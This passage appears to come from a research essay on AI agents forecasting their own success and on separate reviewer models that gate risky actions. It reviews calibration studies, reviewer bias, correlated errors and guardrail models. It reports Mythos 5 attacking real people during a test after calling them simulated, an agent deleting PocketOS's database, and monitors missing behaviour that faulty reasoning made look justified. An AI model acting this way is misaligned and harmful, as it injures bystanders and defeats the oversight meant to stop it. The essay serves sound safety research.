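An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.30 means that forecasts are off by 30 percentage points on average.

### Forecasts before, during and after coding work

Kaddour's group took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects that affect about four files each. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted all of them. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success at several points:

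- Before the work, it had the task description and could read the project's files and history.
- During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trajectory.
- After the work, it saw the patch (the finished set of changes) and the project with those changes in place.
- In a variant of the review after the work, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

The second agent could never run code or change files, so it had no test results to go by.

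| Model (actual success rate) | Estimate | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| | Ordinary review | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | Bug-finding review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Ordinary review | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | Bug-finding review | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
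| | Ordinary review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| | Bug-finding review | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 |

All three models were far too optimistic, which is the dangerous kind of error for a gate. When the work had failed, 62% of the estimates still put the chance of success at 70% or more, whereas only 11% were below 30% when it had succeeded. Even the models' best Brier scores, where lower is better, were worse than those of a forecaster that always gave the model's average success rate. GPT scored 0.31 against 0.23 for that forecaster, Gemini 0.51 against 0.17, and Claude 0.26 against 0.20.

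The models' forecasts only weakly separated successes from failures, with every AUROC between 0.51 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Because there were only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for forecasts made before the work are wide, from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so either model might have done little better than guessing.

Watching the work in progress didn't clearly help the models predict success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which is below its actual success rate. The estimates fell about as much for runs that succeeded as for runs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve. Only Gemini got better at telling successes from failures, with its discrimination score rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

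In all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made after it, although the reviewers had more information. One task involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name that the underlying Chromium software uses for the setting. The reviewer read the finished patch, found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

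Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a model reviewing a patch anchors on how plausible the code looks, while a model forecasting without one has to think about what makes the task hard. Plausibility is a poor guide to correctness because capable models write wrong code that looks right. If this explanation is correct, a model that checks actions beforehand could have the same problem, since it also reads a plausible proposal without seeing its result. But the differences in AUROC between reviewing and forecasting were only 0.02 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant.

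### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

A reviewer who asks whether a patch is correct may mostly notice its good points, so the bug-finding prompt tells the model to search for edge cases and gaps first. It worked well on another failed patch, this one for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch was meant to make a new identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

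Across the 100 tasks, the prompt produced the lowest ECE for every model, at a bit more than twice the cost of an ordinary review ($0.52 against $0.23). The reviewer may have found real faults, or the prompt may simply have lowered all its estimates of success. When most patches fail, lowering every estimate improves calibration even if the reviewer finds no real faults.

To separate these, Kaddour's group compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

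| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered the estimates. Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction that fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed results, corrected them much better, reducing the ECE of the ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. But the ordinary reviews barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the corrected estimates are presumably close to 35% for nearly every patch and do little to show which patches are bad.

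For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed patches, which suggests that searching for bugs added information. The evidence is weak, since differences this large would arise by chance fairly often (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Given cases like OpenLibrary, I still expect some real effect for models that can trace code, but we need a larger test to measure its size.

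A small test with 25 patches gave little support to the idea that reviewers are overconfident mainly because they favour their own model's work. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both reviewers therefore preferred GPT's patches, and GPT did solve more tasks than Gemini over the full set. There was also no sign that using a reviewer from another company fixes the overconfidence, since expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.38 and 0.56 in all four combinations of reviewer and patch author.

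### Good decisions from bad estimates

The models' forecasts had no consequences in these coding tests. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also tested what models do with their forecasts when failure costs money.

Barkan's group first asked models to forecast whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. The group warned them in the prompt that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake, but every model was still overconfident. Most did better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from the ones they would fail. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two apart. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend, though several of their models still made this distinction better than most Claude models. The group switched off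 the models' hidden reasoning for this test, because a model could otherwise solve the whole problem before giving its forecast. Models might do better if they could think first.

In the next experiment, each model was offered nine programming jobs in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and saw the result if it had accepted. The tested models could solve only half of the problems, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

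If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so a model that maximizes average profit should accept when *p* is above 50%. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance of success for a kind of job that it completes only 40% of the time. Accepting is the right decision given that estimate, which implies an average profit of 60 cents per job, but the model loses an average of 20 cents because the estimate is too high.

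Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and looked for a cutoff in stated confidence in each group, above which the model accepted and below which it declined. Nearly all decisions fitted such a cutoff, and the cutoffs were consistent with a model that always prefers more money but dislikes risk. This is a lenient standard of rationality, since many patterns would pass it. For example, a model that acted on a lower confidence than it stated would look the same as one that disliked risk. Still, the results suggest that the models' main fault was in their forecasts rather than in how they used them.

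Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective after failures and earned considerably more, mostly by accepting fewer jobs. Their ability to tell feasible jobs from infeasible ones barely improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting jobs and earned about nothing. Even after nine offers, every model's average forecast of success stayed above the true rate of 50%. The prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so the models had more help than an agent would normally get.

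In a final experiment, ten models worked through 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real coding problems, and gave a new forecast after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models gave more confident forecasts as they worked, including on tasks they eventually failed. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it.

This rise contrasts with the fall that Kaddour's group saw in Claude Opus 4.5. One difference is that Barkan's group asked the agent in the middle of its own work, while Kaddour's group showed the partial work to a fresh copy. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it, which would fit this contrast. But the models and tasks also differed, and fresh copies were far too optimistic about finished patches, so commitment explains at most part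 of the overconfidence.

### Newer models and corrected probabilities

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. In the newest test, they were better at telling which tasks they would complete, but they still overestimated their chances. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on controlling a simulated person in 100 household tasks, from waving to mopping up a stain and then sitting down. Before starting each task, the model predicted which requirements it would meet and gave the probability that this prediction was exactly right. Because the models usually predicted that they would meet nearly all of the requirements, this probability is close to a forecast of success.

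The table shows how well these probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones, and the ECE before and after a statistical correction.

| Model | AUROC | ECE as stated | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
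| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Part of the overconfidence came from the test itself. In about half the runs, the simulator secretly disturbed the work, for instance by making the person drop an object. A model could not have foreseen the particular accident, although a cautious forecaster would allow for accidents in general.

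All eight models judged their work more accurately after doing it than they forecast it beforehand, whereas the coding tests tended to show the opposite. This may be because the models had a picture of the room and a record of what had happened after a household task, whereas Kaddour's reviewers saw a patch but could not run it. Evidence of results seems to help more than a detailed proposal does, but a model checking an action before it runs usually has only the proposal.

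*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks in a computer terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success after reading only the task description. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the figures were 15, 24 and 41.

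On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than the other two models, but much of the difference came from its higher success rate. Adding each model's overconfidence to its actual success rate gives similar average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%, while the success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. On one task, which required a web service that checks login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A fall in overconfidence from one generation of models to the next therefore doesn't by itself show that the newer models are better forecasters.

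The correction that Yang and colleagues used is cheap and helped every model. It turns a stated probability *q* into

*q*′ = σ(*a* · logit(*q*) + *b*)

Here logit(*q*) is the logarithm of the odds, *q*/(1 − *q*), and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Changing *b* moves all forecasts up or down, and changing *a* spreads them out or squeezes them together. The researchers chose *a* and *b* using some of the tasks and measured the ECE on the others. Since *a* can't be negative, the correction never reverses the order of two forecasts, even when a model rates a task it will fail above an easy one.

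Gemini 3.8 Flash was an extreme case when the models had to judge, during the work, whether their last action had brought progress. Its confidence in these judgements had an AUROC of 0.53, hardly above chance. The correction put all its confidence values in one bin and reduced the ECE to 0.0003. The corrected values were almost perfectly calibrated but practically useless for deciding which judgements to check.

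A correction also needs past results from similar work. Task failure is common, so an operator can collect hundreds of examples in a short time. But at the 0.1% base rate of harm used earlier, 10,000 actions would supply only 10 harmful examples to fit the curve, and a new model or a new kind of task might need a new curve.

### Hard tasks, long runs and bad luck

The AUROCs in the household test are much higher than those from SWE-bench Pro. Some of the difference probably comes from the mix of tasks. Fifteen of the household tasks needed only a bodily action such as a wave, while 35 combined several goals. A model could rank many pairs of tasks correctly just by rating simple actions like waving as easier.

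That is still useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent, but not for telling whether a particular attempt is going wrong. Many published scores mix the two. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates them using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. At every step, the model stated an action and its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The AUROC of that confidence was 0.740 when all steps from all attempts were pooled, but 0.562 at the first step.

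Pooling steps from different attempts inflates the AUROC because failed attempts tend to last longer. For example, if a successful attempt takes 10 steps and a failed one takes 50, each step can be scored only by how early it comes, with earlier steps scoring higher. Across the 500 pairs of one successful and one failed step, the successful step wins or ties often enough to give an AUROC of 0.90, even though the score uses no information about the task. In ALFWorld, the same rule reached an AUROC of 0.817 and beat the model's stated confidence. The rule can't distinguish between attempts at the first step, and the model's stated confidence was little help there either. When Hathidara turned off random sampling, the model answered exactly 50% at the start of all 64 tasks tried.

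The model then trained on the outcomes of its own attempts. It tried each task six times, and every step earned a reward that depended on its stated confidence *c* and the final outcome *Y*, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

The average reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success. If the true chance is 20%, a *c* of 20% gives an average reward of 0.84, and a *c* of 80% gives 0.48. Other terms in the reward kept answers in the required format and discouraged confidence values from all ending up at the same extreme.

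In four versions of this training, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of that drop came from lower confidence overall, which fell from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. Fewer than 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so a model that always predicted 6% would have had an ECE near zero. The rise in AUROC at the first step, from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, is better evidence of learning. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%, so the forecasts improved without reducing performance.

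The trained model got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. In ALFWorld, it did not measurably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. In a second text game, it did show this improvement in the first few steps, but a comparison run could not establish that the confidence reward caused it.

Some of the missing information may already have been in the model. Before training, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next word predicted success on recorded runs better than its stated confidence did in all three environments tested. In ALFWorld, the AUROC was 0.74 for next-word uncertainty and 0.52 for stated confidence. Part of this gap remained after controlling for run length. An operator who can read a model's word probabilities may therefore predict success better from them than by asking the model, at least if the model is small and has not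 been trained for this purpose.

Larger studies of coding agents find the same confusion between hard tasks and bad attempts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, even though it gives every attempt at the same task the same score. In the paper's data, more than 99.9% of the pairs used to calculate a pooled AUROC were attempts at different tasks or by different models.

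Systems that watched the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when the comparison was limited to attempts by the same model at the same task. Stopping bad runs early would save resources only with a score of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that early signals mislead partly because an agent with low confidence halfway through a search can switch direction and succeed, while one with high confidence can still fail.

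Task difficulty is easier to predict, and a separate predictor can do it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that used features of each task to make forecasts before any agent started. It scored 0.84 on unseen coding problems, and 0.79 when given only the problem statement. These scores come from a different benchmark than the 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, so they aren't directly comparable. Even so, an operator with a large record of past results should probably train a predictor on it before relying on a model's forecast of its own performance.

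### Foreseeing that a task will fail and foreseeing how

Even when a model correctly predicts failure, the right response depends on the cause. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three. If the task is too hard for any available model, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. If the attempt merely went badly, the same model should try again. They found that predictors given the first part of a run mostly detected hard tasks and weak models. Such predictors therefore tend to predict failure in the cases where trying again is least likely to work.

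Chance also limits what anyone can predict. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 53% of the variation in results to task difficulty and 42% to differences between attempts by the same model. A forecast made before a run can account for the task's difficulty, but not for differences that only arise during the run. Newer models may be more consistent.

A failure is hard to explain even after it has happened. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six leading models to find the first mistake in coding runs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the right step in 26.8% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7.2%. The models were much better at judging whether a run had failed. The right step may also be hard to define. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted an agent from every step of its own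 failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. At 66% of the steps labelled as the failure, the agent's chance of success did not change.

Models sometimes name a specific risk in advance, as with the Chromium setting in the qutebrowser task. Kaddour's group scored the models' probabilities but not their reasons, so the experiment can't show how often such warnings were right.

Nor does any of these forecasts cover damage. A gate that weighs severity needs something like

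expected damage = Σ P(outcome) × (damage from that outcome)

summed over everything that might happen, including outcomes in which the task succeeds and something else breaks. P(IS) gives only the total probability of the successful outcomes. Improving at tasks may not supply the rest. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 leading models recognize when they should not act, and found this ability largely independent of their ability to solve tasks. The best model reached 59.5%.

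Suppose the agent at PocketOS had correctly estimated that it had a 90% chance of fixing the credential problem. A failure could have meant either an error message in the test environment or the loss of the company's database.

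## Whether a separate model sees what the acting model misses

An agent that misjudges its own plans would do less damage if another copy of its model, which hadn't seen the agent's conversation, caught the mistakes before they took effect.

### Herd's internal review

Seth Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, proposed building such a reviewer into the agent. Herd had in mind programs like AutoGPT, which prompt a language model repeatedly to plan and act towards a goal. The review works roughly like this:

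1. The agent writes a plan.
2. A fresh instance of the model reads the plan and answers scripted questions, such as how the plan could fail to achieve its goals and what its worst side effect could be.
3. A new instance estimates the odds of each failure or side effect. It answers several versions of the question, and a program averages the estimates.
4. The model revises the plan with these dangers in view, or the system asks a person if a danger is severe and likely enough to cross a threshold.

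The first questions resemble a premortem, and the estimates that follow are forecasts. Herd expected developers to accept the cost of the review because it can also check whether the plan will work, which they want to know anyway. A deliberately harmful plan would also have to get past several instances of the model instead of one.

Questions about odds need careful wording. Herd's sample question is about the odds of a side effect "if something unexpected happens". Suppose something unexpected happens in 2% of runs and the model answers 20%. The risk from such surprises is then 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%, and a gate that used the 20% directly would stop far too many plans. The question also leaves out harm that occurs when nothing unexpected happens. For example, PocketOS lost the backups on its volume because Railway's system worked as documented.

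Herd names several limits of internal review. A reviewer has the blind spots of the language model it runs on, and better tools help the planner as much as the reviewer. Any bias or planted instruction in the plan's description reaches the reviewer too. A model's written reasoning may hide meanings or differ from what produced the plan. Developers will be tempted to weaken a review that costs too much or vetoes too many plans. Even if the review works perfectly, the system may understand its goals differently from the people who set them. Herd concludes that internal review is not reliable enough to let an agent run on its own, and would combine it with outside review and other safeguards.

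Herd offered the proposal without an experiment. Later studies have tested most of the assumptions behind it, though usually one at a time.

### A reviewer with no commitment to the plan

A fresh instance judges an action that it did not itself just produce. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters by varying where the same action appeared in a conversation. In some conditions, a model wrote a code patch and rated it in the same reply or in its next one. In the comparison condition, it rated the patch in a new conversation, where the patch appeared as text from the user.

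In the new conversation, the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next reply and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply, mainly because it rated incorrect patches higher. In another setting, the models had followed hidden instructions to write insecure code, and the bias made them five times as likely to approve such a patch.

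Telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its ratings by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias depends on where the patch appears in the conversation, so a fresh copy of the same model avoids it even when the author isn't hidden. Letting the model do more hidden reasoning did not consistently help.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct errors that seem to come from someone else but leave identical errors in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models and that adding the single word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. Prompting a model to reconsider may therefore provide part of the benefit of a separate reviewer.

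There is a good case for reviewing in a fresh context, but doing so removes only one source of error. Kaddour's reviewers also worked in a fresh context, yet they barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Khullar and colleagues used an older set of coding problems, and the models wrote each patch in a single action. They did not test long runs, in which a reviewer has to read the agent's accumulated history.

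### What a direct question brings out

Models often fail to use knowledge they can state correctly when asked. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems. One problem gives the share of German books in a library as 10% and later as 20%. The researchers gave each problem to fifteen models twice, once without comment and once with an instruction to check the premises.

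| Model | Reported the error unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 35.3% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |

Some models with extended reasoning mentioned an inconsistency in their hidden reasoning but not in their answers, so the first column understates what they detected. The instruction still made a very large difference, which supports asking a checking model directly about hazards instead of hoping the acting agent will mention them.

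But no model reported more than 78% of the errors, even when told to look for them. The researchers never gave the models problems without errors with the same instruction, so the test doesn't show how often a model told to find a flaw will invent one.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, looked for the same gap in agents. They collected 328 episodes in which an agent took a risky action with simulated tools, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. From each episode they made three tests:

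- The model read a short, general description of the situation and the action, and said whether it was risky. Every model passed at least 98% of these tests.
- The model read the full record of the episode and answered the same question. The average pass rate was 78%.
- The model took over as the agent just before the risky action. On average, it acted safely in 13% of cases.

These figures exaggerate the gap. Every episode was risky, so a model that answered "risky" every time would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The researchers had also picked situations in which agents had already gone wrong, which made a low score on the last test likely. Almost all the models date from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

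Tang and colleagues then gave each agent a reviewer that ran on the same model. A second prompt first turned the record into a general description, because the models judged general descriptions more accurately than the records themselves. In one case, the reviewer flagged the date range of some financial data when it lacked the description, but with the description it flagged that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent.

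Across eight models, an average of 14% of outcomes were safe with no safeguards, 45% with safety instructions in the agent's own prompt, and 69% with the reviewer. The agents could therefore use much of the knowledge they had failed to apply without the help of a second model, although the reviewer did better than the instructions for all eight. A language model graded the outcomes, and the false alarm rate is unknown because the set contained no harmless episodes.

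Newer evidence comes from *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, after stating that they were simulated. AISI reports that no harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, adding facts that showed the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

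With about four added facts, Mythos 5 began to say more than half the time, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every run, even with sixteen added facts. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they called the attack harmful when asked. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, possibly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

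A gate that asked these models the right question and acted on the answer would have stopped many of the simulated attacks, but the wording of the question matters. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence in only three models that actions didn't match answers.

In the original incident, a copy of Mythos 5 that read the unedited summary would probably have approved the attack, because the model needed about four extra facts before its correct answers outnumbered the wrong ones. Its answers also got worse as the task went on, although the evidence had not changed in a way that justified this. In effect, the agent's notes passed its mistake on to the next reader.

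Those notes can also mislead other reviewers. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. In one, a model took signs that a person used AI coding tools as evidence that they were an AI. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which pressure to finish the task biases the conclusion. They also point to a similar incident at Anthropic, where the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the agent's faulty reasoning made it look justified.

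A reviewer with no task to finish should have less of this bias, and the Scientist AI proposal would go further by training a predictor that has no goals. A simpler precaution is to have the reviewer assess the action and the raw evidence before it reads the agent's explanation, though none of these experiments tested that order. A reviewer that never sees the explanation could miss a legitimate reason for an unusual action.

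### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hazardous actions without noticing the hazard in 100 of them. A reviewer also misses 10% of hazards when tested alone. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the agent missed)

| Relation between their errors | Agent misses | Reviewer also misses | Share that both miss |
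|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Reviewer misses half of what the agent misses | 100 | 50 | 5% |

In the second case, the reviewer halves the number of unnoticed hazards but still leaves five times as many as in the first. Its score when tested alone is the same in both cases. To find out which case applies, an operator has to test the reviewer on hazards that this agent missed.

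Most of the available evidence concerns exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

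Choosing a reviewer from another company would have helped only a little. After the researchers accounted for other model features, having the same developer raised models' agreement in their errors by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers.

These percentages describe which wrong answer two models give once both are wrong. They do not show how often both go wrong together, which is what the example needs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer, called CAPA:

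κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from its stated probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 means complete agreement.

If two models each answer yes-or-no questions about a hazard correctly 90% of the time, they would agree by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If their errors are independent, their observed agreement is also 82% and κ is 0. If both are wrong in 5% of cases, both are right in 85%, so they agree in 90% and κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

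Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that similarity between models from different developers, measured by κ, rose with accuracy. They also had nine models judge the answers of others, and every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between similarity and marks remained after controlling for accuracy. A reviewer may therefore approve an agent's mistake because the reviewer would have made the same one.

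Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel that includes somewhat newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

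effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many judges join, the number cannot exceed 1/*φ*, which is about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel.

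The same formula limits how much the averaging in Herd's proposal can help. Repeated estimates from one model presumably share more errors than estimates from models in seven families. Averaging would reduce the random variation between the repeated estimates but leave any error they all share.

If the two models in the worked example each miss 10% of hazards, Kohli's correlation of 0.39 means that both miss about 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09 = 4.5% of them. This is close to the row in which the reviewer misses half of what the agent misses. The figure is only a rough guide, because people often disagree about how two sentences relate, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, in which the judges compared pairs of answers. For planning, 5% is a safer assumption than 1%.

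A majority vote may also be the wrong rule for a gate. At least one of Kohli's judges was right on 95% of the items, so the vote often overruled a correct judge. A gate that stops an action whenever any reviewer objects would use more of those correct answers. It would also raise more false alarms, since at least one judge was wrong on 71% of the items.

Giving the reviewer different evidence may do more to keep it from repeating the agent's mistakes than using a different brand of model. Switching brands did not eliminate overconfidence in the small test by Kaddour's group. At PocketOS, a copy of the agent's own model with access to Railway's documentation would have had a better chance of catching the mistake than a rival model that saw only the delete request. This is an inference from one accident, and researchers need to test it by varying the model and the evidence separately.

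### Trained checking models against general ones

Developers can also train a model specifically to check actions. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built one called TS-Guard in *ToolSafe*. It reads the user's request, the history and the proposed tool call, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call is safe. During training, it earned a full reward for getting all three judgments right and lost a third of that reward for each one it got wrong.

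Mou and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on recorded steps from three collections of agent runs. AgentHarm contains harmful requests from users, AgentDojo contains instructions an attacker has planted in data the agent reads, and ASB contains a mix of attacks. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy and recall the researchers report and the number of safe steps in each collection. Steps the researchers labelled controversial count as unsafe.

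| Collection | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o false alarms | TS-Guard recall | TS-Guard false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 96% | 78% | 97% | 46% |
| ASB | 60% | 29% | 94% | 4% |
| AgentDojo | 100% | 62% | 89% | 7% |

The main advantage of the specialised model, TS-Guard, over GPT-4o is that it flags far fewer safe steps, which makes it much easier to work with. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o caught every unsafe step but also flagged most of the safe ones, while TS-Guard missed about a tenth of the unsafe steps. But if only 0.1% of steps were unsafe, the base rate used earlier, only about 1.2% of TS-Guard's warnings would be correct, even with its AgentDojo error rates.

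TS-Guard did best on ASB, but it was trained on runs from three of ASB's ten subject areas and tested on the other seven. AgentDojo and AgentHarm were not in its training data, so they better show how it handles unfamiliar cases. On AgentHarm, it still flagged nearly half of the safe steps. The comparison with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, doesn't show whether training would still give an advantage over current general models.

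Specialized training alone did not guarantee an advantage even over GPT-4o. ShieldAgent-THU and Safiron, two other models trained to check agents, were more accurate than GPT-4o on AgentDojo but less accurate on the other two collections. Qwen3Guard, a model trained to moderate what chatbots read and write, caught 85% of the unsafe steps on AgentHarm but under 2% on AgentDojo. The harmful requests in AgentHarm resemble the material Qwen3Guard was trained on, whereas the planted instructions in AgentDojo can lead to tool calls that contain nothing offensive.

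In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to get around such narrowness with a router that sends each conversation to a guardrail trained for that kind of threat. They collected 32,460 examples in 15 unsafe categories, and the combined system handled unfamiliar data better than strong single guardrails did. The router still needs a suitable specialist for each case.

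A separate model may have no advantage in catching accidents. In Mou and colleagues' collections, the danger always starts with a malicious user or an attacker's planted instruction. The agent at PocketOS had an honest user and met no attacker. TS-Guard's first two questions, which cover those two dangers, would correctly have been answered "no", and its judgement would have depended entirely on whether it could tell that the deletion was unsafe.

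## Bounding the probability that an action causes harm

In accidents like the one at PocketOS, there is no attacker or forbidden request to detect, so a checking model has to estimate how likely the action is to cause harm. The most ambitious proposal is to build a system that only estimates this probability, and to block every action whose estimate exceeds a limit. Its supporters also want a mathematical guarantee that the true probability is no higher than the estimate.

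### A predictor without goals

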